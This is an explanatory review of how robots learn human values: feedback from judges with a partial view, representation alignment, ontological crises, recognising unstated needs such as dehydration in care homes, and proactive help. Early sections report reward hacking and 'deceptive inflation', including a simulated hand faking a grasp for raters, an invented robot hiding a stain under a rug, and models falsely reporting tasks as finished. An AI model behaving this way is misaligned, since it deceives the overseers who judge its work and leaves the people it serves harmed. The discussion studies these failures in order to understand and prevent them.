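Robots also learn from people who judge their behaviour, and these people may have a worse view than the robot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their system fitted a reward function to the answers using a similar rule to the one above, in which people are more likely to choose a clip the higher its total reward. It then trained a simulated robot to earn that reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

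OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people watching approved, which reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

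Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which allows for careless mistakes that cancel out over many comparisons. But everyone who watched the hand from that angle had the same misleading view, so their mistakes did not cancel out, and more comparisons would only have made the system more confident in the wrong answer.

Some things can't be seen in a video from any angle. The standard versions of these simulated tasks penalise a robot for using large torques, the twisting forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a human supervisor can't see torques. That omission could be serious in a care home. A relative watching a video of a robot helping her father out of a chair can see whether he stood up, but not how hard the robot gripped his arm.

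In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically. In their model, a human judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the robot's behaviour by how good she believes it was. Ordinary training treats her scores as if she had seen everything, so it rewards the robot for how good its behaviour looks to her.

Suppose a resident spills tea, and a carer judges the robot's work from a photograph taken at the door. The robot can wipe the stain, which removes it half the time and otherwise leaves it in view, or slide a rug over it. In this invented example, a clean floor is worth 10, a visible stain 0 and a hidden stain −5, because the tea soaks in and nobody deals with it. When the carer sees no stain, she thinks the floor is 90 per cent likely to be clean and 10 per cent likely to have a covered stain, so she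 scores the photograph 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

| What the robot does | True value, on average | Carer's score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes the floor | 5 | 4.25 |
| Covers the stain | −5 | 8.5 |
| Leaves the stain | 0 | 0 |

The robot learns to move the rug over the stain, and it never learns to wipe the floor, however suspicious the carer is. Covering the stain scores highest until she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that something is hidden when the floor looks clean. Beyond that point, a floor that looks clean seems worse to her than a stained one, so the robot learns to leave the tea where it is.

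Lang and colleagues call behaviour like moving the rug "deceptive inflation". The robot increases the judge's overestimate of its work and gets a better score as a result. They count this as deception because of its effect on the judge's beliefs, so the robot doesn't have to intend anything. Their own example is a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation.

The opposite failure is "overjustification", in which the robot does worse work to stop the judge underestimating it. A robot might photograph every patch of floor it has wiped, and so have time to clean only half the room. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the behaviour that looks best to the judge isn't actually the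 best, training on the judge's scores must lead to at least one of the two failures.

### Working out what the judge believed

If designers know what the judge can see and what she assumes about the rest, they can at least partly correct for her limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small software-installation problems with a simulated judge. Ordinary training did not find the best behaviour in any of them. Training that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

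The correction can fail, as it does with the spilled tea. Suppose the robot's designers know that the carer's score of 8.5 is 90 per cent her value for a clean floor and 10 per cent her value for a hidden stain. Values of 10 and −5 fit this score, but so do 8 and 13, since 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 13 is also 8.5. With the second pair, she would prefer a stain under the rug to a clean floor. More photographs from the door won't help the robot choose between the pairs, because her scores for them always mix the two values in the same proportion. Lang and colleagues call this uncertainty "ambiguity", and show that in some situations there is none.

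Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the judge's beliefs more realistically. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the robot grasped the object", and believe each one to be present to some degree, rather than working out a probability for every possible sequence of events. If the designers know that a judge believed the robot had grasped the object, they can attribute her approval to grasping. The robot then learns that grasping is good, even if it grasped nothing in the clip she judged.

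They also give a condition under which the ambiguity disappears. Roughly, what the judge sees must give her beliefs varied enough to distinguish every combination of features that can occur. The carer's photographs from the door don't meet this condition. If she also scored a few photographs with the rug rolled back, the designers could learn how she feels about hidden stains, and then use the 8.5 to calculate how much she values a clean floor.

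Designers don't have a list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might contain enough information to substitute for such a list. They show mathematically when this would work, but they present the suggestion as preliminary and leave testing it to others.

It is often simpler to show the judge more, as OpenAI did with the white lines. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy judgements from a partial view with a few from a full view that take more effort. In the care home, a staff member might lift the rug one evening in ten. They also suggest letting people question the system about what happened, but its answers would have to be reliable. Those of the models in Zhou and colleagues' household tests would probably not have been, since the models had usually not met the goal when they reported that they had finished.

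### Can behaviour ever reveal values?

Each of these methods separates what a person wants from what she believes and how well she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never provide this separation. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns her wishes into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. A robot sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those same actions.

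Alice's three trips fit a woman who prefers the bakery, doesn't know about the unlocked buildings and usually chooses what she likes. They fit equally well a woman who prefers fast food, doesn't know about the buildings either and usually chooses what she likes *least*. At the courtyards, the second woman avoids going home because she would like that best. On the open street, she walks past the fast food and goes to the bakery, which she likes less. The two women would do the same thing every day, so even a year of watching wouldn't show which one Alice was.

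Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second account of Alice, absurd as it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the wishes and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally simple. Some useless accounts are probably simpler than the true one. For example, a robot could suppose that Alice wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that her only wish is to do exactly what she does at each moment. A true account must include all her biases and how strong each one is, which takes a much longer program.

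Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, such as which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A robot would need some of these "normative assumptions" built in. Rane and colleagues gave their participants one by telling them that each walker would go to the preferred colour if it seemed accessible.

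People can also tell a robot what they want. This helps a great deal in practice, but speech is also behaviour, and a robot can learn from it only by assuming that people mostly mean what they say. Davidson argued that anyone interpreting a stranger's language has to make a similar assumption about the stranger's beliefs. A language model has probably learned many such assumptions from human writing. These may make its guesses about Alice sensible, but they might suit some people better than others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

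The objection doesn't defeat methods like Rane and colleagues', but it shows how much they depend on their designers' assumptions. It also suggests a danger in making them more flexible, because a robot that can attribute any choice to ignorance can explain away any choice it didn't expect. Suppose a resident refuses his physiotherapy every morning. He may believe that the exercises will damage his new hip, or he may understand them and not want to do them. If the robot wrongly assumes that he is mistaken, it will keep urging him to do something he has decided against, and if it wrongly assumes that he is well informed, it may leave him in bed because of a misunderstanding. A nurse could explain that the exercises are safe. If he believes her and still refuses, that is good evidence that he doesn't want to do them.

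## How can a robot learn which features of a task matter to people?

A robot can allow for what Alice doesn't know about a building only if it can represent whether a door is locked. The same applies to anything else a person knows or cares about. Roboticists use the term "features" for the aspects of a task that a robot represents. For a robot carrying coffee, these might be the tilt of the mug and the length of the robot's path. If the person also cares about her laptop, the robot needs a feature for the laptop before it can learn how much she cares.

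### Measuring the match

To measure how similarly a person and a robot make sense of what they observe, Bobu and colleagues define a score for representation alignment, the degree to which a robot's representation captures a person's:

ψ(φ<sub>R</sub>, φ<sub>H</sub>) = −min<sub>*F*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> ‖*F*<sup>T</sup>φ<sub>R</sub>(*o*<sub>R</sub>) − φ<sub>H</sub>(*o*<sub>H</sub>)‖² − *λ* · dim(Φ<sub>R</sub>)

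The robot and the person each represent a situation as a list of numbers. The linear map *F* estimates each of the person's numbers by multiplying the robot's numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. The formula adds up the squared errors of the best such map over all situations, then adds a penalty of *λ* for each number in the robot's list. The minus signs make zero the best possible score.

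The formula reflects four requirements. The robot's representation should capture everything relevant to what the person wants, and the errors measure how far it falls short. It should also leave out what is irrelevant, so the formula includes a penalty. For example, if the laptop was on the left in every demonstration, a robot that represents left and right might learn to avoid the left side of the table.

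People should be able to teach the representation with little time and effort, so the map has to be linear. A robot that stores the coordinates of the mug and the laptop has enough information to calculate the distance between them, but distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so a learner might need many examples to discover the formula. Finally, people should be able to understand the representation. The score has no term for this because Bobu and colleagues think it takes little extra work once the robot can translate its representation into the person's. The robot could then show the person examples labelled with its translation.

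Suppose a person cares about tilt and about keeping coffee away from her laptop, while the robot represents tilt and path length. It can take four routes, each a metre long:

| Route | Tilt | Over the laptop? (person only) | Path length (robot only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, over the laptop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Level, over bare table | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tilted, over the laptop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted, over bare table | 1 | 0 | 1 |

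The robot's numbers give the tilt exactly but contain no information about the laptop, so the best linear estimate for the laptop is 0.5 on every route. The squared error is 0.25 per route and 1 in total. If *λ* is 0.1, the score is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. Adding a laptop feature removes the error and raises the score to −0.3, and dropping path length, which this person doesn't care about, raises it to −0.2. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so a robot that used the raw image would lose 92,160 points for size alone.

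Reward learning can't make up for the missing feature, because the robot describes the two level routes with the same pair of numbers. More corrections could make the robot behave worse. When the person pushes the arm around the laptop, the path gets longer and the tilt stays the same. A robot that can adjust only the weights of its two features will infer that she likes long routes, and may then take detours even when the table is empty.

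One weakness of the score is that it weights errors equally in all situations. If the mug passes near a laptop once in a thousand trips, leaving the laptop out of the features barely lowers the average score, even though the owner may remember only that trip.

### What each kind of representation asks of a teacher

Bobu and colleagues compare four kinds of representation, which demand different work from people:

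| Representation | In the coffee task | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Every pixel and joint angle | Demonstrations, sometimes thousands for each task |
| Feature set | Tilt, distance from the laptop | A definition or a lesson for each feature |
| Learned embedding | A short list of numbers produced by a neural network | Practice tasks chosen by a designer, or users' answers to questions |
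| Graph | Objects joined by relations, such as "mug on top of table" | The objects and relations, entered by hand or learned from large data sets |

A practice task is an exercise whose answer nobody needs, such as predicting the next camera image. To do the exercise, the network has to build a compact description of the scene, which the designer hopes will be useful for other things. This saves users work, but the description may leave out whatever the exercise didn't require. Graphs are easier for people to read but laborious to build. Twenty objects, for example, form 190 pairs, each of which may need a relation.

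The review concludes that more structure improves alignment but always requires more human effort. The evidence is thin, since few studies have measured alignment and none of the studies the review compares includes graphs. In one of these studies, features that people taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations. When the taught features were noisy, they were about as bad as raw observations.

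### Teaching a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let a robot ask for a lesson when the features it knows can't explain a person's correction. The robot uses her push to estimate *β*, a measure of how reliably she chooses well. If the push looks close to random however the robot weights its features, *β* is low, and the robot assumes that it lacks a feature rather than that she is careless. Bobu and colleagues list the difficulty of telling these two cases apart among the field's open problems. A clumsy push from someone with a tremor could set off an unnecessary lesson.

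In the lesson, the person gives the robot "feature traces". For each one, she holds the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot learns from the order of the positions, because each one should be closer to the laptop than those after it. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the study, contains 741 comparisons, one for each pair of positions. Ten such traces provide 7,410, and the method adds 90 more by treating the starting points as equal to one another and doing the same for the end points. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then uses the original push to work out how much weight the new feature should have.

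In the first test, expert teachers used a real seven-jointed arm to teach the network six features, such as height above the table and distance from a person. The network learned most of them well from about ten traces, but did less well on a feature for passing between two objects. Another experiment compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning from complete demonstrations, in three tasks where the robot lacked one feature. The demonstrations contained more data, but the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of teaching.

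Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were somewhat worse than the experts' but far better than chance. Rewards built on the novices' features still performed better than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although experts had supplied the corrections that set the weights. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study shows that people can teach a feature described to them, but not that they can identify what bothered them about a robot's behaviour and then teach that.

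*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to a robot that hasn't started work. The person first teaches every feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes feature traces as purely supplementary because the robot still needs other feedback to learn how much each feature matters.

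Bobu and colleagues concede that people may not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort this way. The widow's two identical cups present another difficulty, because whether a cup belonged to her late husband doesn't change by degrees as she moves the arm.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into separate features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give them the easier task of choosing which two of three movements are most alike. Suppose a robot carries a level mug around the left side of a laptop in one video and around the right side in another. In a third, it follows almost the same path as in the first but passes over the keyboard. Someone worried about the laptop will pair the first two, even though the first and third look more alike on screen.

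The network turns each movement into a list of numbers, and training adjusts these lists so that their distances agree with the answers. For movements *A* and *B*, which the person paired, and *C*, which she left out, part of the training error is

max(*d*(*A*, *B*) − *d*(*A*, *C*) + *α*, 0)

If *B* starts at a distance of 4 from *A*, *C* starts at a distance of 1 from *A*, and the margin *α* is 1, the error is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. It falls to 0 once *C* is at least 1 further from *A* than *B* is. The other part of the error compares the distances from *B* to *A* and *C* in the same way.

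In a simulation with four features, each movement of a robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers. With 100 answers from a simulated person, the method did no better than a network with random settings, but with 1,000 it beat every alternative the researchers tried. Networks that first learned from questions about which movement was better often did worse than the random network. The researchers suspect that these networks had learned features that happened to go with the preferences in the training data, and that this bias made them a worse starting point than random settings.

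Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about two features, height above the table and distance from a laptop. The representation learned from their answers predicted the two features about twice as well as a random representation, but it improved predictions of people's preferences much less than in simulation. Some participants changed their minds about what was similar when they rotated the view. Others struggled when two movements matched on one feature and differed on the other, because the answer then depends on which feature matters more, a judgment that similarity questions were supposed to avoid.

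### Learning what to look at in a video

These two methods worked from measured positions and angles, but most robots have to start from camera images, which contain far more detail. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) present Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which uses people's preferences to adjust a visual encoder, the part of a system that reduces an image to a short list of numbers.

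In RAPL, a person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the best video is closer to the middle one than to the worst. The method measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames in the way that minimizes the total difference, so a good movement at a different speed can still count as a good match. The robot then earns a reward for behaviour that closely matches a demonstration the person liked. RAPL uses the rankings only to learn what to look at, whereas ordinary preference learning has to use the same answers to learn both what to look at and how to score it.

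The 2023 experiments took place in simulation, and a program ranked the videos in place of a person. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. After 150 rankings, RAPL's robot succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward. Robots trained by ordinary preference learning on the same rankings succeeded no more than about 10 per cent of the time. With only 25 rankings, RAPL's robot still succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. Heat maps showed that the encoder from ordinary preference learning responded strongly to the robot's own arm and the background, while RAPL's responded mainly to the objects and the goal, which may explain the difference.

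A reward learned from videos of one make of robot arm also worked for another make, which is encouraging for robots whose bodies differ from their teachers'. But two industrial arms resemble each other much more than either resembles a person. The tests also made control easier than it would be in a home, because the robots received exact object positions and used images only for the reward.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, moved to a real arm and real rankings. The arm already knew how to do three tasks, but often in ways the user disliked. She wanted it to lift a cup by the handle, hold a bag of crisps by its edge, and pick up a fork by the handle before placing it gently in a bowl. Collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, so the researchers collected 20 and had RAPL generate another 200 from them. They then adjusted the robot's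 behaviour to fit the generated rankings and tried each task in 15 arrangements. The scores are the share of attempts the user approved of:

| Training | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary preference learning, 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary preference learning, 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Human rankings used directly, 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

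RAPL and ordinary preference learning with 100 human rankings have the same average success rate, about 0.67. With 15 attempts per task, a gap of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so these results can't show which method is better. RAPL's advantage over ordinary preference learning with 20 rankings is much larger and appears in all three tasks.

RAPL's success with preference questions doesn't necessarily contradict *SIRL*'s finding that they are a poor way to teach a representation. *SIRL* tested whether one representation could serve many preferences, while RAPL learned a representation for one preference in one task. The 2024 experiments don't show that the same encoder would help if the user later wanted the crisps crushed for a recipe.

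### Whose representation?

The alignment score compares the robot's representation with the person's, which nobody can observe directly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no practical way to solve their equation, and Tian and colleagues call an exact solution impossible. They therefore approximate the person's representation from her answers to questions. This is reasonable, since people also learn what matters to one another through what they say and do.

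The evidence that it works is weaker than it first appears. In the simulations, researchers chose the "human" features themselves so they could check whether the robot had recovered them. In the studies of feature traces and similarity questions, they told participants which features to think about. *SIRL* acknowledges that its participants' representations were almost "engineered". Recovering two features from people who have just heard about them is a fairly easy test for a robot.

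People also differ in which features they care about. One resident may watch for spills, while her neighbour, who is hard of hearing, wants the robot to stay where she can see its face. Bobu and colleagues suggest combining everyone's features, learning a separate set for each person, or starting with a combined set and adapting it to individuals. A combined set works if each resident's reward function can give zero weight to features she doesn't care about. But if each of thirty residents adds two unusual features, the robot has sixty more features that could match a resident's behaviour by coincidence and be mistaken for her preferences.

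*SIRL* offers some support for sharing a representation between people. A representation trained on nine people's answers predicted the tenth person's preferences almost as well as one trained on all ten. But all ten had heard about the same two features, so the result is weak evidence that sharing would work for a resident who cares about something the others have never considered.

The person's representation may also be the wrong one to copy, as with the resident who can't feel how hot her bath is. If her representation leaves out the temperature, including it doesn't raise the robot's alignment score, and the extra number lowers the score by *λ*. Bobu and colleagues think robots should sometimes keep such information. They describe cases where a robot knows something useful that a person doesn't, and suggest that the robot could teach the person with labelled examples. Their formula,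 though, measures only how well the robot has learned from the person.

### When the robot's world has no place for the value

A designer may solve all these problems and then replace the robot's model of the world with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the set of states and objects in such a model its "ontology". A goal defined in one ontology may have no clear meaning in another, a problem he calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. Its new model is based on quantum physics and may not contain atoms, so the agent can't work out which states it should prefer.

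Designers could avoid the problem by stating goals in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world rather than the readings, which an agent may learn to manipulate. The simulated hand that appeared to grasp an object by moving in front of the camera shows how easily this can happen.

His own proposal is to translate between the models by looking for a mapping in each direction, so that either model could predict the results of actions and the sensor readings in place of the other. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

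The program matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. Other goals would carry over less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The search also produced several different answers, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. He says the method would take too much computation for large models.

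De Blanc's method would also fail on the two cups on the widow's shelf, for a different reason. Suppose the robot's old software recorded which cup was her husband's, and an update replaces it with software that represents only shapes and positions. The method matches states by what they predict. Both cups look the same to the camera and respond the same way to the gripper, so the best mapping gives each an even chance of being his. A sticker under his cup would solve the problem, because the new software could then observe a difference. Replacing the camera or gripper would cause another problem, because the method assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change.

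De Blanc points out that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they cope. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid and now explain it as the motion of molecules. The new theory didn't change whether people liked warm baths, because the water felt the same on their skin. A robot without that feeling would have to connect "warm" to something else that stays the same when its model changes, such as what the resident says when she gets into the bath.

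## How can a robot recognise needs that nobody has stated?

Corrections, rankings and feature lessons all depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Older people who are dehydrated often don't notice, because thirst weakens with age. Jimoh, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Beverage Intake and Drinking Patterns*, interviewed 188 residents of 56 British care homes and took blood samples. They found that 20 per cent were dehydrated, judging by the concentration of dissolved particles in their blood. Just before the blood test, the researchers asked each resident whether they felt thirsty. Neither the residents' answers nor the staff's opinions of who was at risk were related to the test results.

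The researchers also followed 22 of the residents for a day each and weighed their drinks. Every home said that residents could ask for a drink at any time, but they rarely did. A robot that used inverse reinforcement learning would see a woman leave her water alone and infer that she doesn't want it, which may well be true even though she needs it.

### Needs, wants and instructions

A need is something a being must have to avoid harm, whether or not it wants or asks for it. A resident may at the same time need water, want to be left alone with the radio, prefer tea to squash, and tell the robot to bring only a small drink.

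The philosopher David Wiggins argues in "Claims of Need" (1985) that people's wants depend on how they think about things, whereas their needs depend on how the world is. A resident can need potassium without having heard of it. Wiggins also separates needs that come from an optional goal, such as needing a ticket to get into a concert, from needs a person can't escape. Someone needs a thing in this stronger sense if she will be harmed without it in every future that is realistic and morally acceptable. By this test, the resident needs water but not tea, because soup or juice would also prevent the harm.

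In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue that physical health and autonomy are basic needs because nobody can take part in any society without them. They distinguish needs from "satisfiers", the things that meet those needs, which vary between cultures and people. This distinction is useful for a robot because a need can be a reason to offer a drink, while the resident's preferences determine which drink. The choice of drink matters, since residents reported finishing 86 per cent of their cups of tea but only 42 per cent of their glasses of water in the drinks diaries that Jimoh and colleagues collected.

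Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, adds three psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (being close to others). Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed about a thousand young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who said these needs were met also reported greater well-being, whether or not they said they strongly wanted them met. This fits the idea that these are needs and not just wants, although a survey at a single time can't show what causes what. The theory also suggests how a helpful robot could do harm. If it brings tea to a woman who used to make her own, it meets her need for water but takes away something she was good at.

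### Interests the brain does not represent

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that this problem goes well beyond thirst. Bodies contain thousands of evolved mechanisms that control blood sugar, fight cancer or sustain a pregnancy, and the brain is unaware of most of them. Miller says these mechanisms have goals in the sense that a thermostat does, and he calls these goals "embodied values". A machine that learns from what people say and choose learns only about what their brains represent, so it could match a person's preferences perfectly and still neglect her liver. People who are asleep, delirious or in a coma can't teach it their preferences.

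Miller concludes that machines will need medical sensors and detailed knowledge of how the body works. He expects alignment to fail if researchers develop very capable AI decades before they have that knowledge.

Medicine weakens this argument, because doctors have written down many of the body's needs. *Hydration Status in Older Adults* describes a European guideline that recommends 1.6 litres of drinks a day for older women and 2 litres for older men. It adds that people need more in hot weather or with a fever, and that patients who retain fluid because of heart, kidney or liver disease should drink less. The resident's brain may not represent her shortage of water, but physiologists have written about shortages like hers, and a language model can learn all this from text. Like a nurse, a machine doesn't need a complete account of the body to protect it.

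The body's behaviour can also be a poor guide to its interests. The old resident's thirst mechanism tolerates a shortage of water, so a robot that relied on it would leave her dehydrated. Doctors judge the mechanism by its consequences for her, and consider her water level too low because studies link dehydration in older people to disability and earlier death. Miller would ask what the mechanism evolved to do, but evolution favours traits that aid reproduction, and these are not always good for the person. He accepts that a person's wishes should sometimes override her body's tendency to stay alive, for example when she has refused treatment in advance for a painful terminal illness.

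Miller is on firmer ground about individuals. A model can know that one care home resident in five is dehydrated without knowing which one.

### Estimating a need from outside

A robot could look for signs of dehydration in a resident's posture, speech, skin and pulse. *Signs and symptoms of low-intake dehydration do not work* (2019) tested 49 such signs on the same 188 residents, including a dry mouth, sunken eyes, tiredness and thirst. No yes-or-no sign exceeded 70 per cent on both sensitivity (the share of dehydrated residents it identified) and specificity (the share of other residents it correctly ruled out). Measurements such as pulse and blood pressure also fell short of the study's standard. Cameras and wearable sensors would detect many of the same signs, so there is little reason to expect a robot to do much better with any one of them.

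Medical judgements can disagree too. *Diagnostic performance of calculated serum osmolarity versus clinical impression for identifying dehydration* (Pourhassan, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' opinions with an estimate of blood concentration, based on blood tests, in about 450 older hospital patients. The estimate was high in only 51 of the 105 patients whom doctors considered dehydrated, and in 121 of the 347 whom they didn't. Some of the disagreement arose because the doctors counted any significant loss of fluid as dehydration, while the estimate measures concentration and rises with blood sugar. A robot trained on either the doctors' opinions or the estimate would learn the errors in that source. *Narrative Review of Low-Intake Dehydration in Older Adults* reports that experts want researchers to develop a bedside device for measuring blood concentration.

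A robot's best source of evidence may be routine. If it serves the drinks, it can weigh each cup before and after and keep a running total, whereas carers' records are often unreliable. Suppose the robot starts from odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) that a resident is dehydrated, then finds that she has left two drinks untouched. If dehydrated residents do this three times as often as others (an invented figure), the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Slow speech might raise them again, but the robot mustn't count the same evidence twice, since tiredness alone may make a resident both speak slowly and ignore her tea.

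The meaning of a cue also depends on the person. An untouched cup of tea may be a warning sign for one resident but normal for a neighbour who always lets his tea go cold before drinking it. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) addresses this by giving the robot a memory, built up over days, of how each user usually acts and what help the robot has given them.

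### Whether to offer a drink

Even a good estimate doesn't settle whether the robot should interrupt someone. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, compare what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it. They take the added value and subtract the added cost, such as a person's effort in undoing a mistake. For a drink of water, this reduces to a simple rule:

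offer if P(she is dehydrated) × benefit of an offer > cost of intruding

Suppose an offer is worth 10 points on average to a dehydrated resident, allowing for the chance that she refuses, and nothing to anybody else. Each offer costs 3 points because it may interrupt a nap or a conversation. The robot should then offer water if it is more than 30 per cent sure that she is dehydrated. The table shows the results for 100 residents, 20 of them dehydrated, if the robot makes one offer to each resident it flags:

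| Sensitivity and specificity | Dehydrated residents flagged | Others flagged | Chance a flagged resident is dehydrated | Net points at 3 per offer | Net points at 1 per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 69% | +102 | +154 |
| 70% | 14 | 24 | 37% | +26 | +102 |
| 60% | 12 | 32 | 27% | −12 | +76 |
| Offers to everyone | 20 | 80 | 20% | −100 | +100 |

If each offer carries a 3-point penalty, a robot that is wrong 30 per cent of the time does some good on balance, but one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time should make no offers. If the penalty is 1 point, the less accurate robot would do better to ignore its estimates and offer everyone a drink, and even the more accurate one gains only 2 points by being selective.

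Since none of the 49 signs passed 70 per cent on both measures, offering drinks to everyone, as people already do with a tea trolley, may be the best policy when interruptions do little harm. The European guideline, as quoted in *The Importance of Optimal Hydration in Patients with Heart Failure*, says that older people "should be offered" a daily amount to drink, without requiring evidence of thirst first. Jimoh and colleagues found that residents who drank enough were offered drinks more often, but they compared only 22 people.

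Some offers do more harm than an interruption. Doctors may limit patients with severe heart failure to between 1.5 and 2 litres of fluid a day. If one resident in twenty has such a limit and an extra drink does her 20 points of harm, the average harm per offer rises by 1 point. At the lower rate, offering drinks to everyone would then have no net benefit. The robot could avoid most of this harm by checking care records first.

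The points are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured how much an interruption bothers a particular resident at a particular moment. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that such penalties are personal and hard to quantify, and their experiments give nearly every action the same penalty. A fifth offer in an afternoon is also likely to annoy the resident more than the first.

### Tests of robots that take the initiative

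Patel and Chernova tested robots that received no instructions in three simulated households. The robots tried to move objects to where the user would soon want them, and a language model playing the user could leave each object there, put it back or move it somewhere else. Their system, GAP, learns a user's goals and routines and avoids repeating moves the user has just rejected. It saved the user a net 17.7 per cent of her actions, compared with 44.4 per cent for a robot that knew the future.

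When a small language model simply predicted what the user would move next, the simulated user undid so much of its work that she took about 2.7 times as many actions as she would have without a robot. With a simpler simulated user who never put things back just because the robot had moved them, the same model saved 19.5 per cent of her actions. The result therefore depends heavily on how real people would react, and none took part in the experiments. The experiments do show that comparing a robot's choices with recordings of past behaviour can be misleading. Two earlier methods scored above 0.6 out of 1 on recordings, but 0.22 and 0.002 with the simulated user who reacted to the robot.

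GAP also learns from a user's habits what she will need. It could fetch a mug for someone who always has tea at four, but if a resident never drinks in the afternoon, it would learn to leave the mug in the cupboard. Patel and Chernova's formula does give a robot credit for achieving something valuable that would not otherwise have happened, but their experiments measured only the effort the robot saved.

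A robot can instead start from a role, such as keeping somebody safe in the kitchen. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ProAgent that does this. One model, trained on about 20,000 videos, checks the scene five times a second and decides whether to step in. A second model decides what to say or do. The researchers gave ProAgent a timing score that combined the share of suitable moments it caught with the share of its responses that were well timed. It scored 42 per cent when they told it what to help with and 33 per cent when they gave it only a role. Both scores were higher than those of every other system they tested.

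When ProAgent was given only a role, it also made 0.18 responses a minute that matched no suitable moment. At that rate, it would interrupt a resident at the wrong time about 150 times in a fourteen-hour day. The real number might be lower, because the test videos were probably more eventful than an afternoon in a care home.

The researchers then tried 60 cases on a small robot called Reachy Mini. ProAgent scored 0.91 for guidance, 0.89 for warnings and 0.85 for responding to people's needs, on a scale from 0 to 1 for doing what the situation required. The next best system at responding to needs, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.68. These scores are encouraging, but they don't count false alarms. Yang and colleagues' examples are also mostly things a camera can see, such as a pot boiling over or a phone left behind. The researchers caution that a well-timed response to a recorded video doesn't prove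 that anyone would benefit.

### Which help people want

Surveys give some idea of which offers people would welcome. For BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated household activities, Chengshu Li and colleagues (2022) asked 1,461 people how much they would benefit if a robot did various everyday tasks. Cleaning jobs such as scrubbing floors ranked near the top and opening presents near the bottom. In a study by Cory-Ann Smarr and colleagues (2014), 21 older people who lived independently tended to prefer a robot for housework and medication reminders, but a person for help with washing, dressing and eating.

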